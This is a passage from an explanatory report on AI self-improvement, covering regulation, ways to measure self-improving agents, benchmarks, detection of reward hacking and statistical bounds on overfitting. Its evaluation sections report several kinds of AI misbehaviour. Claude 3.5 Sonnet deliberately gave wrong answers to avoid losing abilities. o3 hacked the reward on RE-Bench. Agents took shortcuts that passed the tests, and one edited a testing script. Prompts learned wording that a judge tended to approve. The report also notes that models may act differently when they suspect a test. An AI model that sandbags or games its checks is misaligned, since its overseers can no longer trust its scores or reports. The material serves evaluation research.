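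In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave new reasons to doubt that compute is a good guide to ability. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he disclosed that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new performance records. These models would therefore seem to fall below California's threshold. They perform well with less compute because better algorithms now get more ability out of the same amount.

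OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, and both better algorithms and more compute lower it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's figure has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Radar Digital adds that improvement on measures of the models' abilities did not speed up as much.

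Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but says it does not capture the reinforcement learning that comes later. The Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Kaplan also warns that limiting loss alone could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may bring its own safety problems.

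Training compute and pretraining loss become even less informative when an agent improves its harness, because neither changes. Thresholds on these measures can still identify which developers to watch, but they can't show when an agent has become more capable since its release.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies report how much compute they spend on each activity, that auditors check the reports, and that a cap limit the share spent on research into new capabilities. Such a cap could cover agents that improve harnesses inside an AI company, even if the agents train no models. But compute used by a customer's self-improving agent would probably count as ordinary service, which the proposal encourages. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by about a year, which they expect to be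 too little without further measures.

### Rules about changes after release

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also use compute to judge later changes to a model. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally takes on the duties of a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Rewriting prompts, memory or tools uses no training compute, so under this test an agent's behaviour could change completely without anyone becoming responsible for a new model.

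The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, are a better fit because they apply to the whole system. They require a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change after release that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. If a system keeps learning, changes that the provider defined and documented in advance do not count. A provider could describe in advance the limits within which an agent may edit its memory, but it could hardly describe every skill the agent might write.

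The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models asks developers who sign it to test a model with tools and supporting code similar to those it will have in use. It also asks them to update their risk report if they have reason to think its conclusions no longer hold, for example because the model has gained access to new tools. This works only if the developer finds out what its customers' agents have changed.

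In the United States, government testing before release began in 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to give a federal institute access to major new models before and after release. Tests of a new model can include a strong harness, but they can't include what customers' agents will later write into their memories.

Companies' own frameworks focus on whether AI can speed up AI research. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a "High" level for a model that helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would, and a "Critical" level for full automation of AI research. The framework also calls for a new review when OpenAI changes how it deploys a model so significantly that the earlier reports no longer apply. Giving a model the ability to save skills could be such a change.

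Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee agents' actions, and how they divide their compute. Outsiders need access to check such figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was an early attempt at such a check. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

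All these measures concern work inside AI companies. A shop's agent that starts giving refunds in exchange for good ratings would not affect any of them.

### Amodei's proposals and their critics

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, proposes five elements for a law on the most advanced AI: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and control over the general pace of progress. He considers a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable.

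The proposal covers much more than tests before release. According to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, companies would have to assess a frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally, and a government agency could block a training run as well as a release. Amodei also prefers limits based on ability to limits based on compute. Ability limits fit the evidence better, but measured ability depends on the harness. A model could score below a limit in the official test and exceed it a few months later, with the same weights, after an agent has improved its tools.

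The speed limit would make companies wait before using a new model to help build the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has committed to 14. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

As Amodei words it, the 14-day commitment covers research to improve the capabilities of future models. It doesn't mention agents that improve their own harnesses, and older models can keep improving theirs during the wait. The commitment slows the cycle in which each new model trains its successor, but has little effect on self-improvement at inference time.

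Some critics think the proposals are far too weak. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) considers a case in which six more generations of models lead to a dangerous level of ability. The six 14-day waits would add up to only 84 days. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a response to Amodei's first essay in September, asked whether the industry should regulate itself at all and noted that Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside the company.

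OpenAI's leaders published their own essay on the day Anthropic announced its waiting period. Parekh reports that they also want shared limits on ability, which companies would raise only as safeguards prove effective. Unlike Amodei, they do not propose a role for government or a way to enforce the limits.

### Who is responsible for a change the agent made?

An agent is not a legal person, so people and companies are responsible for the changes it makes. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misled about a refund. A company that lets an agent rewrite its own rules would be unlikely to avoid liability by blaming the agent.

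Dividing responsibility among the companies involved is harder when an agent can rewrite itself. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system is normally the company that sells it under its own name. A customer that substantially modifies the system takes over the provider's duties. The act does not directly settle who made the modification if the agent rewrote itself during normal use in a way nobody planned. A court would probably look at who switched on the agent's ability to rewrite itself and who could have limited it.

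The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, is clearer about self-improvement. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider how its ability to keep learning affects it. A manufacturer also remains liable for a defect that appears after sale if the defect is caused by software the manufacturer still controls. In the United States, according to Parekh, Amodei wants companies to remain open to lawsuits even if they comply with the proposed rules.

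Suppose the Git hook in Mao and colleagues' example leaks a company's passwords. The employee who first asked for it is the obvious person to blame, but the employer also let all its staff share one set of skills, and the maker of the harness built it to save procedures without checking them. The model's developer may be able to show that the model refused such requests in every test before release. Investigators could trace the leak to the original request if the harness kept each version of the skill with the task that produced it. With only the latest version, they might find only a standard procedure that the agent had written itself.

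## How can this ability be measured?

A law that limits AI by ability, as Amodei proposes, needs a way to measure that ability. The final score is not enough to measure an agent that improves through scored attempts, because a high score can come from a good first guess, many attempts, a flawed evaluator or real learning. Only real learning suggests that the agent will keep getting better after release.

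### What to measure

The basic measurement is a curve of the best score so far against the number of evaluations, with a second curve against cost. The first curve also shows how many evaluations an agent needs to reach a chosen score. Hur and Lee (2026), in *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck*, call this number "trials-to-target" and plan to use it for laboratory experiments, where every trial takes time and materials.

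AgenticBBO-Bench, the black-box optimization benchmark from Chen and colleagues, reduces the curve to one number:

```
S = 0.7 × (average of q(b₁), q(b₂), ..., q(b_B)) + 0.3 × q(b_B)
```

Here B is the number of evaluations allowed, bⱼ is the best score after j evaluations, and q puts the scores of different tasks on one scale. Suppose two agents have four evaluations each and both finish at 0.8. One climbs through 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, so its result is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.59. The other starts at 0.8 and never improves, so its result is 0.8. The formula rewards early success but doesn't show whether an agent learned anything.

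Five other quantities help to explain where a score came from:

```
advantage over sampling = loop's best score − best-of-N score, at equal budget
feedback effect         = result with true scores − result with shuffled scores
proxy gap after n steps = gain in visible score − gain in held-out score
transfer                = improved agent's score − original agent's score, on new tasks
improver gain           = gain from the new improver − gain from the old one,
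                          with the same starting agent and budget
```

An optimizer can do worse than independent sampling. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, gave several methods five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the command-line benchmark, and averaged the results over three models. When the methods could not see the official tests, a single attempt with the original harness solved 68.2% of tasks. Having the model pick one of five independent attempts raised this to 72.3%, while revising the harness over five rounds gave 67.4%. When the tests were available, independent sampling solved 82.0% of tasks in at least one of five attempts, and harness revision solved 79.0%.

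The feedback effect was near zero for the older models in Gupta and colleagues' gene experiments and clearly positive for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Wainrib and colleagues' test. Hur and Lee describe a simpler "random-label test". An agent passes it if shuffling the labels changes its choices, even if true feedback doesn't improve those choices.

The proxy gap matters because a loop can report progress when there is none. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) considers a loop that tries 99 changes, none of which makes any difference, with independent random error in each score. On average, the loop still accepts 4.2 of the changes. If the errors follow a bell curve, it reports a gain of about 2.5 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 5.2 points, as in the earlier example of 50 agent designs, the false gain would be about 13 points.

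Real systems show large gaps too. According to Chen, Zhu and Zheng, a coding agent called the Mendel Gödel Machine raised its score from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 tasks that guided its search, but gained only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two other benchmarks. Those benchmarks may be harder, so overfitting may not explain the whole difference.

Improvements to a harness may not transfer to new tasks at all. Wang and colleagues also revised harnesses on 45 Terminal-Bench tasks and chose the best version on 10 more. On the remaining 34, the average score was 63.2% both before and after the revisions. In *TransHarness* (2026), a harness that Meta-Harness had evolved on other tasks scored 69.0% on a new programming benchmark, compared with 73.2% for the harness it started from. *HarnessCompass* (2026) sets a useful example by reporting separate scores for the 50 tasks used in the search and 450 others,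 along with the number of rounds.

### Two agents with the same final score

The table uses invented numbers. Both agents start at 40 points on the visible and held-out tests, spend $200 on 100 evaluations, and finish with a visible score of 70.

| Measure (invented numbers) | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Final visible score | 70 | 70 |
| Evaluations needed to reach 65 | 70 | 8 |
| Best-of-N score for the same $200 | 58 | 69 |
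| Advantage over sampling | +12 | +1 |
| Final score with shuffled feedback | 59 | 70 |
| Feedback effect | +11 | 0 |
| Proxy gap after 20 evaluations | 2 | 5 |
| Proxy gap after 100 evaluations | 4 | 16 |
| Transfer to new tasks | +9 | −1 |
| Improver gain | +3 | 0 |

Agent B is mostly a good guesser. It suits someone who can run only ten evaluations, but its held-out score is 54, so more than half of its apparent improvement does not carry over to the held-out test. Agent A has a held-out score of 66, uses its feedback, and does better on tasks it has not practised. A release-day test would therefore be a poorer guide to what Agent A can do after months of work than to what Agent B can. Agent A's improver gain of 3 points could be luck unless it appears in repeated runs.

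### Testing whether an agent is a better improver

The improver gain is the hardest of these quantities to measure. It requires what Chen, Zhu and Zheng call a swap test, in which the old and new improvers work on the same agent. Testing them on different agents with the same starting score is not enough. In their example, two agents both score zero, but any improver would add 0.1 to the first and 0.8 to the second. If the old improver works on the first agent and the new one on the second, the new improver looks far better although the two are equally good.

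When the Darwin Gödel Machine was compared with a version whose editor stayed fixed, letting the editor change helped over a whole run. But the two editors were soon working on different agents, so the comparison doesn't measure how well each would improve the same agent.

A system called MetaRSI passed a swap test. Its researchers made two copies of one agent, then had the original improver work on one copy and the updated improver work on the other, with the same budget. The original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2.

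*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, from Weco AI, reports a less favourable result. Weco's system, AIDE², spent eight days rewriting a research agent and accepted seven of 99 proposed versions. The final agent matched or beat the company's human-designed agent on four benchmarks not used in the selection. In an "ignition test", the researchers then compared the best agent from the first half of the run with the human-designed agent to see which was better at improving other agents. Each had three runs of 50 steps to improve the same starting agent.

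The evolved improver's runs averaged a final score of 0.780, compared with 0.782 for the human-designed one. The evolved improver got close to its final score in about 20 steps, compared with 40, but the researchers consider three runs too few to draw a conclusion. The evolved agent was compared with the product of two years of engineering rather than with its own ancestor, so it may still have become a better improver than it once was.

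### Benchmarks that allow many attempts

METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, has seven machine-learning research tasks, such as making a training program faster. Agents can score their work repeatedly within a time limit, and human experts did the same tasks. With two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts, but with eight hours the experts were slightly ahead. The comparison is out of date because models have improved greatly since then, but it showed that whether agents or experts score higher can depend on the time limit.

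AlgoTune, from 2025, tests how well agents can speed up more than 150 standard numerical routines. An evaluator checks that each new version gives correct answers and then times it. With a budget of $1 per task, the benchmark's first agent achieved an average speed-up of about 1.7 times.

OpenAI's MLE-bench, also from 2024, has become the usual test of machine-learning engineering. *MLEvolve* (2026) describes it as a set of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. Experienced engineers could solve 22 of them in under two hours, while 15 would take more than ten. The agent normally has 24 hours and can test any number of models on data it sets aside. The benchmark then grades its submission on hidden data and awards a medal if it would have placed high enough among the human competitors.

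In 2024, OpenAI's best agent won medals in 16.9% of the competitions. *Pro² Agent* (2026) gives these more recent results:

| System | Language model | Time limit | Medal rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48 hours | 76.0 |
| ScienceFlow | DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 24 hours | 70.2 |
| Iris | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 64.9 |
| Kapso | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24 hours | 50.7 |

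The time limits and hardware differ, so the table does not rank the models. The top result comes from a single run.

Medals are also a noisy measure. In *MLE-World* (2026), the AIDE agent won gold with 11.8% of its submissions, twice the rate of the Fusion method. But Fusion's submissions ranked 10.4 percentile points higher on average against the human competitors. On many tasks, no method ever won a medal, so the medal rate could not show progress on them.

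On the five tasks that AgenticBBO-Bench uses to compare models, ordinary Bayesian optimization averaged 0.493, better than three of the seven language models. Results varied widely by task. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.821 on molecular design and 0.125 on chip layout, where Bayesian optimization scored 0.531.

Many newer benchmarks focus on self-improvement. *RecurSciBench* (2026), which tests whether experience from some scientific tasks helps with others, groups these benchmarks by what they measure. RSI-Exam and AI4AI-Bench test repeated research and algorithm improvement, RSIBench-Data tests training data creation, and SEAGym and EvoAgentBench test transfer to new tasks.

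In AI4AI-Bench, a coding agent has four hours on a graphics processor to improve the training algorithm in one of ten research projects. The blog post *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) reports that agents sometimes succeed, but not reliably, and that the result depends heavily on how much reasoning the tester allows. Chen, Zhu and Zheng report that in RSIBench-Data, 78% of the searches that continued past their best score ended with a worse final attempt.

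Other projects provide environments for such tests. *RSIGym* (2026) lets an agent generate data, train a model and change its harness under one shared budget. It compares six models across five benchmarks. *RSI-Forge* (2026) turned published papers into 210 research tasks in 18 fields, though expert reviewers found that some tasks were vulnerable to shortcuts.

### How AI companies test research ability

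Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on abilities and risks, with each major model. In one of its tests, the model repeatedly tries to speed up a program that trains a small language model. The May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 reports that the model made the program about three times as fast on average, and equates a fourfold speed-up with four to eight hours of human work. According to besthub.dev's *Recursive AI Takes Its First Step*, Anthropic's 2026 report *When AI Builds Itself* says that Claude can make training code about 52 times as fast, probably on a similar test.

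The increase is large, but its practical meaning is uncertain because a speed-up depends on how slow the original program was. Engineers have already removed most easy inefficiencies from the code that trains leading models. AlphaEvolve's improvement to matrix multiplication, for example, cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. A test with a clear numerical score also can't measure how well a model chooses research questions.

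OpenAI's system cards from 2025 include MLE-bench and a set of questions about 20 real problems that each delayed a major project at the company by at least a day. These questions are closer to ordinary research work, but they test diagnosis rather than improvement over many attempts. An outside evaluation, Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index*, scores models on the research needed to build another model and compares their results with those of published methods and humans.

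### Why a test gives only a lower bound

A genuine success shows that an agent can do a task, but a failure may be due to a weak harness, too small a budget or an empty memory rather than a lack of ability.

Wang and colleagues tested how the harness affects scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to work out. The score compares the number of moves an agent needs with the number people need. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could rewrite its memory, skills and tools during play. GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 21.1 to 38.2. Agents had 2,000 moves with either harness, although they may have used extra tokens to write tools.

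Revising the harness worked much better on the games than on Terminal-Bench. Wang and colleagues suggest that the games reward adapting to unfamiliar rules, whereas a simple harness is enough for most of the Terminal-Bench tasks that the models can solve. A company that ran only Terminal-Bench could therefore conclude that its model gains nothing from revising its harness.

The result also depends on the time limit and the number of attempts. In *ScienceFlow* (2026), the system had won a medal on 35 of the 75 MLE-bench tasks after four hours and on 54 by the end, counting a task if any of three runs succeeded. In the original MLE-bench experiments, giving the best agent eight tries at each task doubled the share of tasks on which it won a medal.

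Most tests start with an empty memory, but a deployed agent may not. In *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026), an agent won medals in 9 of 22 MLE-bench competitions on a first pass and in 17 after accumulating skills over several phases. Some of that gain may come from having more attempts, but a company that tested only the first pass would not see any of the gain.

Models may also recognize that they are being tested. In 2024, Apollo Research told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to do its best on an arithmetic test, but let it read that a high score would lead to the removal of its mathematical abilities. In some runs, it deliberately gave wrong answers. A model could also avoid cheating because it suspects a test, which would make its measured rate of reward hacking too low. Gabor and colleagues raise this possibility about their own results, because models could probably tell that their test environment was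 artificial.

### How evaluators detect false gains

A test score gives a lower bound on an agent's ability only if the agent really did the work. Gabor and colleagues' EvilGenie benchmark compares hidden tests, file-edit checks and model judges as ways to detect cheating. Each of its 154 hard programming problems comes in a folder with tests that the agent can read and edit, but the researchers held back up to 30% of each problem's tests.

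Held-out tests failed some genuine attempts and missed some shortcuts. Fourteen solutions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven of these were reward hacks, three used crude shortcuts, and four were genuine attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three other shortcuts by Claude Code passed every held-out test because those tests had the same gaps as the visible ones.

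Checking for file edits was even less informative. It flagged six solutions, all from Google's Gemini CLI. In five, the agent deleted the test files after its program passed, apparently to tidy up. In the sixth, it changed the testing script, but its program was correct anyway.

Model judges did best at detecting hacks. On problems with a clear correct answer, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case, and two older models made no mistakes. But people reviewed only the solutions that at least one method had flagged, plus a few others, so these figures probably leave out any hack that every method missed. Gabor and colleagues cite another study in which judges did much worse on larger programs.

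A judge becomes less reliable if the loop optimizes against it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a system in which a model's own judge approved 72% of its answers at first and 94% later, while the share of correct answers stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same errors. A new set of questions would not have exposed the problem if the same judge had graded them.

The rate of cheating also depends on the test. METR found that OpenAI's o3 hacked the reward in 30.4% of its RE-Bench runs but in only 0.7% of runs on another set of tasks, perhaps because RE-Bench shows agents the scoring code. Letting agents check their score repeatedly makes a benchmark useful for studying feedback loops, but it can also make the benchmark easier to game.

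### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Tests sometimes accept wrong answers. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) took 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write incorrect solutions that would still pass the official tests, then ran each solution to check. The model succeeded on nine tasks in the first round and on 14 (28.5%) after up to three rounds.

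The paper appeared in June 2026, but Rajan finished the audit in October 2025 with a model that was already far from the strongest. A stronger model might find weaknesses in more of the tasks. However, all 14 tasks came from two of the benchmark's 12 software projects, so the percentage may not hold for the whole benchmark.

Rajan also compared the scores of 134 systems on the two kinds of task. After adjustment for difficulty, the systems scored 14.1 percentage points higher on the tasks with weak tests (95% confidence interval 11.8 to 16.5). That interval is probably much too narrow because all 134 systems faced the same 49 tasks. If the 14 tasks with weak tests happened to be easier in some other way, every system would benefit. The comparison fits the idea that weak tests inflate scores but doesn't show that any system cheated.

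Repairing tests is difficult to automate. Rajan had a language model write additional tests to block the incorrect solutions, and a model acting as judge rated 10 of 11 problem tasks as fixed. But 65 of the 105 new tests that could be checked also rejected the correct solution. After software discarded these and the model tried again, nine tasks passed both the check and the judge. Running every new test on a known correct solution is a simple way to catch faults that the judge missed.

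### A minimal reporting standard

The standard below combines Chen, Zhu and Zheng's recommendations with the checks used in the other studies. No organization has adopted it in this form. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, and the right-hand column shows how many of them report each item.

| What to report | What it rules out | Current practice |
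|---|---|---|
| Final score on tasks not used for any selection | Overfitting to the search tasks | 60% |
| Visible and held-out scores at the same points during the run | A proxy gap that grows unnoticed | 11% |
| Best-of-N or another simple method at equal cost | Gains that come only from more attempts | 37% |
| The same loop with shuffled scores or a similar control | Gains that do not depend on feedback | 19% |
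| At least two complete runs, with held-out results for each | One lucky run | 22% |
| A swap test, if the study claims a better improver | A better agent mistaken for a better improver | 4 of 26 studies with this claim |
| The model, harness, starting memory, tools and total cost | Comparisons between unequal set-ups | Not counted |
| A check for reward hacking, with its known error rate | Scores from flawed tests | Not counted |

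An AI assistant did most of the classification, so the percentages are uncertain. The 60% for fully separate tasks is probably too high, because people checked a random sample of the studies and found that only 45% had used them. The 19% for shuffled scores and similar controls may be too low.

Complete reruns require the most resources, since a single run of AIDE² or the Darwin Gödel Machine takes a week or more. Chen, Zhu and Zheng accept that some teams lack the resources for them, and ask those teams to limit their claims to the one run they observed.

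## How can it be bounded?

Two mathematical bounds limit what a loop can do in future, and they need few assumptions about the model. One limits how far best-of-N sampling can shift a model's behaviour, and the other limits how much a feedback loop can overfit to its test items. Neither helps if the evaluator measures the wrong thing, so engineers also need practical limits.

### How far blind sampling can shift a model

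Best-of-N sampling changes how often each response reaches the user, but it can't return a response that the model would never give. Suppose the model gives response y with probability p(y), and best-of-N returns it with probability q(y). The usual measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has a fixed upper limit:

```
KL = sum over all responses y of  q(y) × ln( q(y)/p(y) )
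KL ≤ ln N − (N − 1)/N
```

The divergence is measured in nats and is zero when selection changes nothing. For N = 100, the limit is 4.61 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats. Picking at random from the best 1 in 37 responses would give the same divergence.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as the exact divergence, is only an upper limit. In the paper's example, a model answers 0 or 1 with equal probability and the evaluator prefers 1. Selection can at most return 1 every time, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N is. The formula is nearly exact when the model rarely gives the same response twice. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends it to other measures of divergence.

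The evaluator can only pick from the N responses drawn, which gives a simpler limit. A behaviour with probability p per draw has a probability of at most N × p after selection. With N = 100, a one-in-a-million behaviour has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being selected. Capping N gives little protection against common faults, though. The shortcut in the earlier example appeared in 2% of attempts, so it had an 87% chance of appearing at least once in 100 draws.

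Capping the number of draws, N, sacrifices less improvement as N grows. Beirami and colleagues show that the selected response beats a single new one at most N/(N + 1) of the time, which is 90% for nine draws and 99% for 99.

A feedback loop has no comparable limit, because each accepted attempt changes the prompt and therefore the probabilities of all later attempts. Limiting the size of each edit does not solve this. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that one added line can change a model's behaviour greatly, while a long addition may do almost nothing. In one working system, a prompt change raised the share of explanations that a model judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted vocabulary that the judge tended to approve, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

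### How much a feedback loop can overfit

The second bound counts how much a loop can find out about its test. Suppose the evaluator scores each candidate on n independent items, with between 0 and 1 point per item. The visible score is the average over these items. The expected score is what the candidate would average on an endless supply of new items of the same kind. If someone chose a candidate without any information about the n items, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the two scores differ by more than g:

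```
P( |visible − expected| > g ) ≤ 2·e^(−2ng²)
```

A feedback loop breaks the condition, because it chooses later candidates after seeing the scores of earlier ones. But if the evaluator's replies are the loop's only information about the items, the possibilities are countable. Imagine fixing all of the model's random choices in advance. The replies then determine every candidate. With k queries and m possible replies to each, the loop can follow at most mᵏ paths, so it can end with at most mᵏ different candidates. The chance that any of them has a gap larger than g is at most mᵏ times the chance for one. Setting that product equal to a small number d and solving for g gives the transcript bound:

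```
gap ≤ √( (k·ln m + ln(2/d)) / (2n) )     with probability at least 1 − d
```

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proves the general result behind this argument, which is that an analysis cannot overfit much if everything learned about the data could fit in a short message.

The table applies the bound to 100 queries with d = 0.05. The exact score on 1,000 right-or-wrong items can take 1,001 values, so m is 1,001. The last column gives the number of items needed to guarantee a gap of at most 0.05.

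| What the evaluator returns | Largest gap with 1,000 items | Items needed for a gap of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| The exact score each time | 0.59 | 250,000 |
| One bit each time (better or not) | 0.19 | 14,600 |
| One bit each time, stopping after five "better" replies | 0.10 | 4,400 |
| Nothing until the end, with all 100 candidates fixed in advance | 0.064 | 1,700 |
| One score, for a single finished candidate | 0.043 | 740 |

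With exact scores, the guarantee is almost useless, because a candidate with a visible score of 0.90 might have an expected score of 0.31. These figures describe the worst case, however, and a typical loop does not extract all the information in its scores.

Written feedback removes the guarantee, because even a 20-token reply can take so many forms that the bound rises far above 1. This is a problem for GEPA and Meta-Harness, which owe much of their success to rich feedback. Designers can get around it by using two sets of items, as GEPA partly does. The optimizer model reads detailed feedback about the first set, and the evaluator returns only single bits about the second. The bound then still holds for the second set.

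### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Two older methods reduce how much an evaluator gives away while letting people or programs keep asking. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed theirs for machine-learning competitions, where teams submit many times and see their scores on a public leaderboard. For each submission, the Ladder does the following:

1. It calculates the score on the hidden data.
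2. If the score beats the team's previous best by more than a set margin, it rounds the new score to the nearest multiple of the margin and publishes it.
3. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best.

With a margin of 0.05, the published score can rise only about 20 times, however often the team submits. The number of possible histories of published scores is therefore small, and Blum and Hardt use this to show that the error grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. On an ordinary leaderboard, the worst-case error grows with the square root of that number.

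The paper that introduced the Ladder compared it with an ordinary leaderboard, using an analyst who knows nothing about the problem. The analyst submits random answers, keeps those that score above average, and combines them by majority vote. On an ordinary leaderboard with 4,000 hidden labels, the combined answer scored much better than chance, but it did no better than chance on other data. The Ladder's published score stayed close to the true score.

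Using the Ladder to recalculate the leaderboard of a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 usable submissions changed only a few places among the top ten, and the differences were not statistically significant. There had been little overfitting in that competition, so the test shows that the Ladder did no harm but doesn't show that it was needed.

*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a more aggressive strategy that can still badly overfit the Ladder on small samples, and proposes a variant that publishes a less exact estimate of the best score. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) proves that adding randomness gives a better guarantee.

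In Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout, the analyst can use a training set freely but can query a second set, the holdout, only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each question, Thresholdout compares the answers from the two sets. If they are close, it returns the training answer, so the analyst learns only that the two are close. If they differ, it returns the holdout answer with random noise added. Only the second kind of reply uses up a budget, so an analyst who rarely overfits can ask an enormous number of questions.

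In a test with 10,000 examples, the labels were coin flips, so no method could predict more than 50% of them. An analyst who reused an ordinary holdout set to choose 500 variables measured an accuracy of over 63%, while Thresholdout gave a figure close to the truth. When 20 of the variables did carry information, the analyst still found a good predictor using Thresholdout. However, Thresholdout's answers could be off by up to four percentage points, and the experiment used looser settings than the mathematical proof requires.

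### Do agents lose anything by seeing less?

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tested a one-bit version of the Ladder on research agents running Claude Opus. The agents trained models on eight datasets, including images, text and census records. After each attempt, they learned only whether it had improved on their best so far. On all eight datasets, their models did as well as or slightly better than those of agents given exact scores, when tested on data neither group had seen.

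Each run allowed 50 queries and stopped after seven improvements. In a run with 5,000 validation items, these limits allow about 14 million possible histories up to the seventh improvement, and the simple bound on the gap is 4.7 percentage points. A more exact calculation for the five classification datasets gave margins between 0.6 and 2.5 points. The observed gaps were at most 1.9 points.

The result suggests that an agent mostly needs to know which of several different ideas works better. But these agents could also experiment on the training data. A loop with no other source of information, such as one that searches for a drug, might lose more if it received only single bits.

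Agents that saw exact scores did not overfit noticeably either, so overfitting is usually less of a danger than in the worst case. Noticeable overfitting appeared when the researchers gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximize the score at all costs. The validation score was then more than 10% better than the score on unseen data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

Bertran and colleagues also found a way to detect overfitting. They had a model summarize each strategy in at most 128 tokens, and a new agent without access to the validation data tried to reproduce the result from the summary. The new agent fell short of the original result at all 38 overfitted checkpoints, but at only 6 of the other 64. The test requires a second training run for every strategy it checks, which takes a lot of compute for large models.

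All these guarantees concern overfitting to a sample, meaning that the visible score is close to what the same evaluator would give on new items. They don't cover flaws in the evaluator itself. If customers give high ratings for unreasonable refunds, collecting more ratings will only confirm that refunds raise the rating. The guarantees also fail if the agent can edit the evaluator or find the answers somewhere else, because both give it information that the count of replies doesn't include.

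### When more optimization makes things worse

If the evaluator is flawed, the true objective often improves for a while and then declines as the proxy score keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect, called over-optimization, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large scoring model in place of human raters because human ratings would have been too expensive. They trained smaller scoring models to imitate it, then used best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning to find responses that the smaller models scored highly.

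For best-of-N, the large model's score followed a simple curve. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, then

```
true score = d × (α − β·d)
```

where α and β depend on the quality of the smaller model. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples and gives a true score of 1. At 9 nats, or about 22,000 samples, the true score is down to 0.75. The extra 22,000 samples would cost money and make the result worse.

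Gao and colleagues fitted the curve to data for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger scoring models trained on more comparisons allowed more optimization before the decline. Reinforcement learning followed a different curve and diverged far more for the same effect, so a limit in nats that is safe for one method may be too strict or too loose for another. Penalizing divergence during training had about the same effect as stopping early.

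Their language models are now old, and α and β are unknown for a new evaluator. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that they varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect. Such a law would help developers decide how far to trust a scoring model before they use it.

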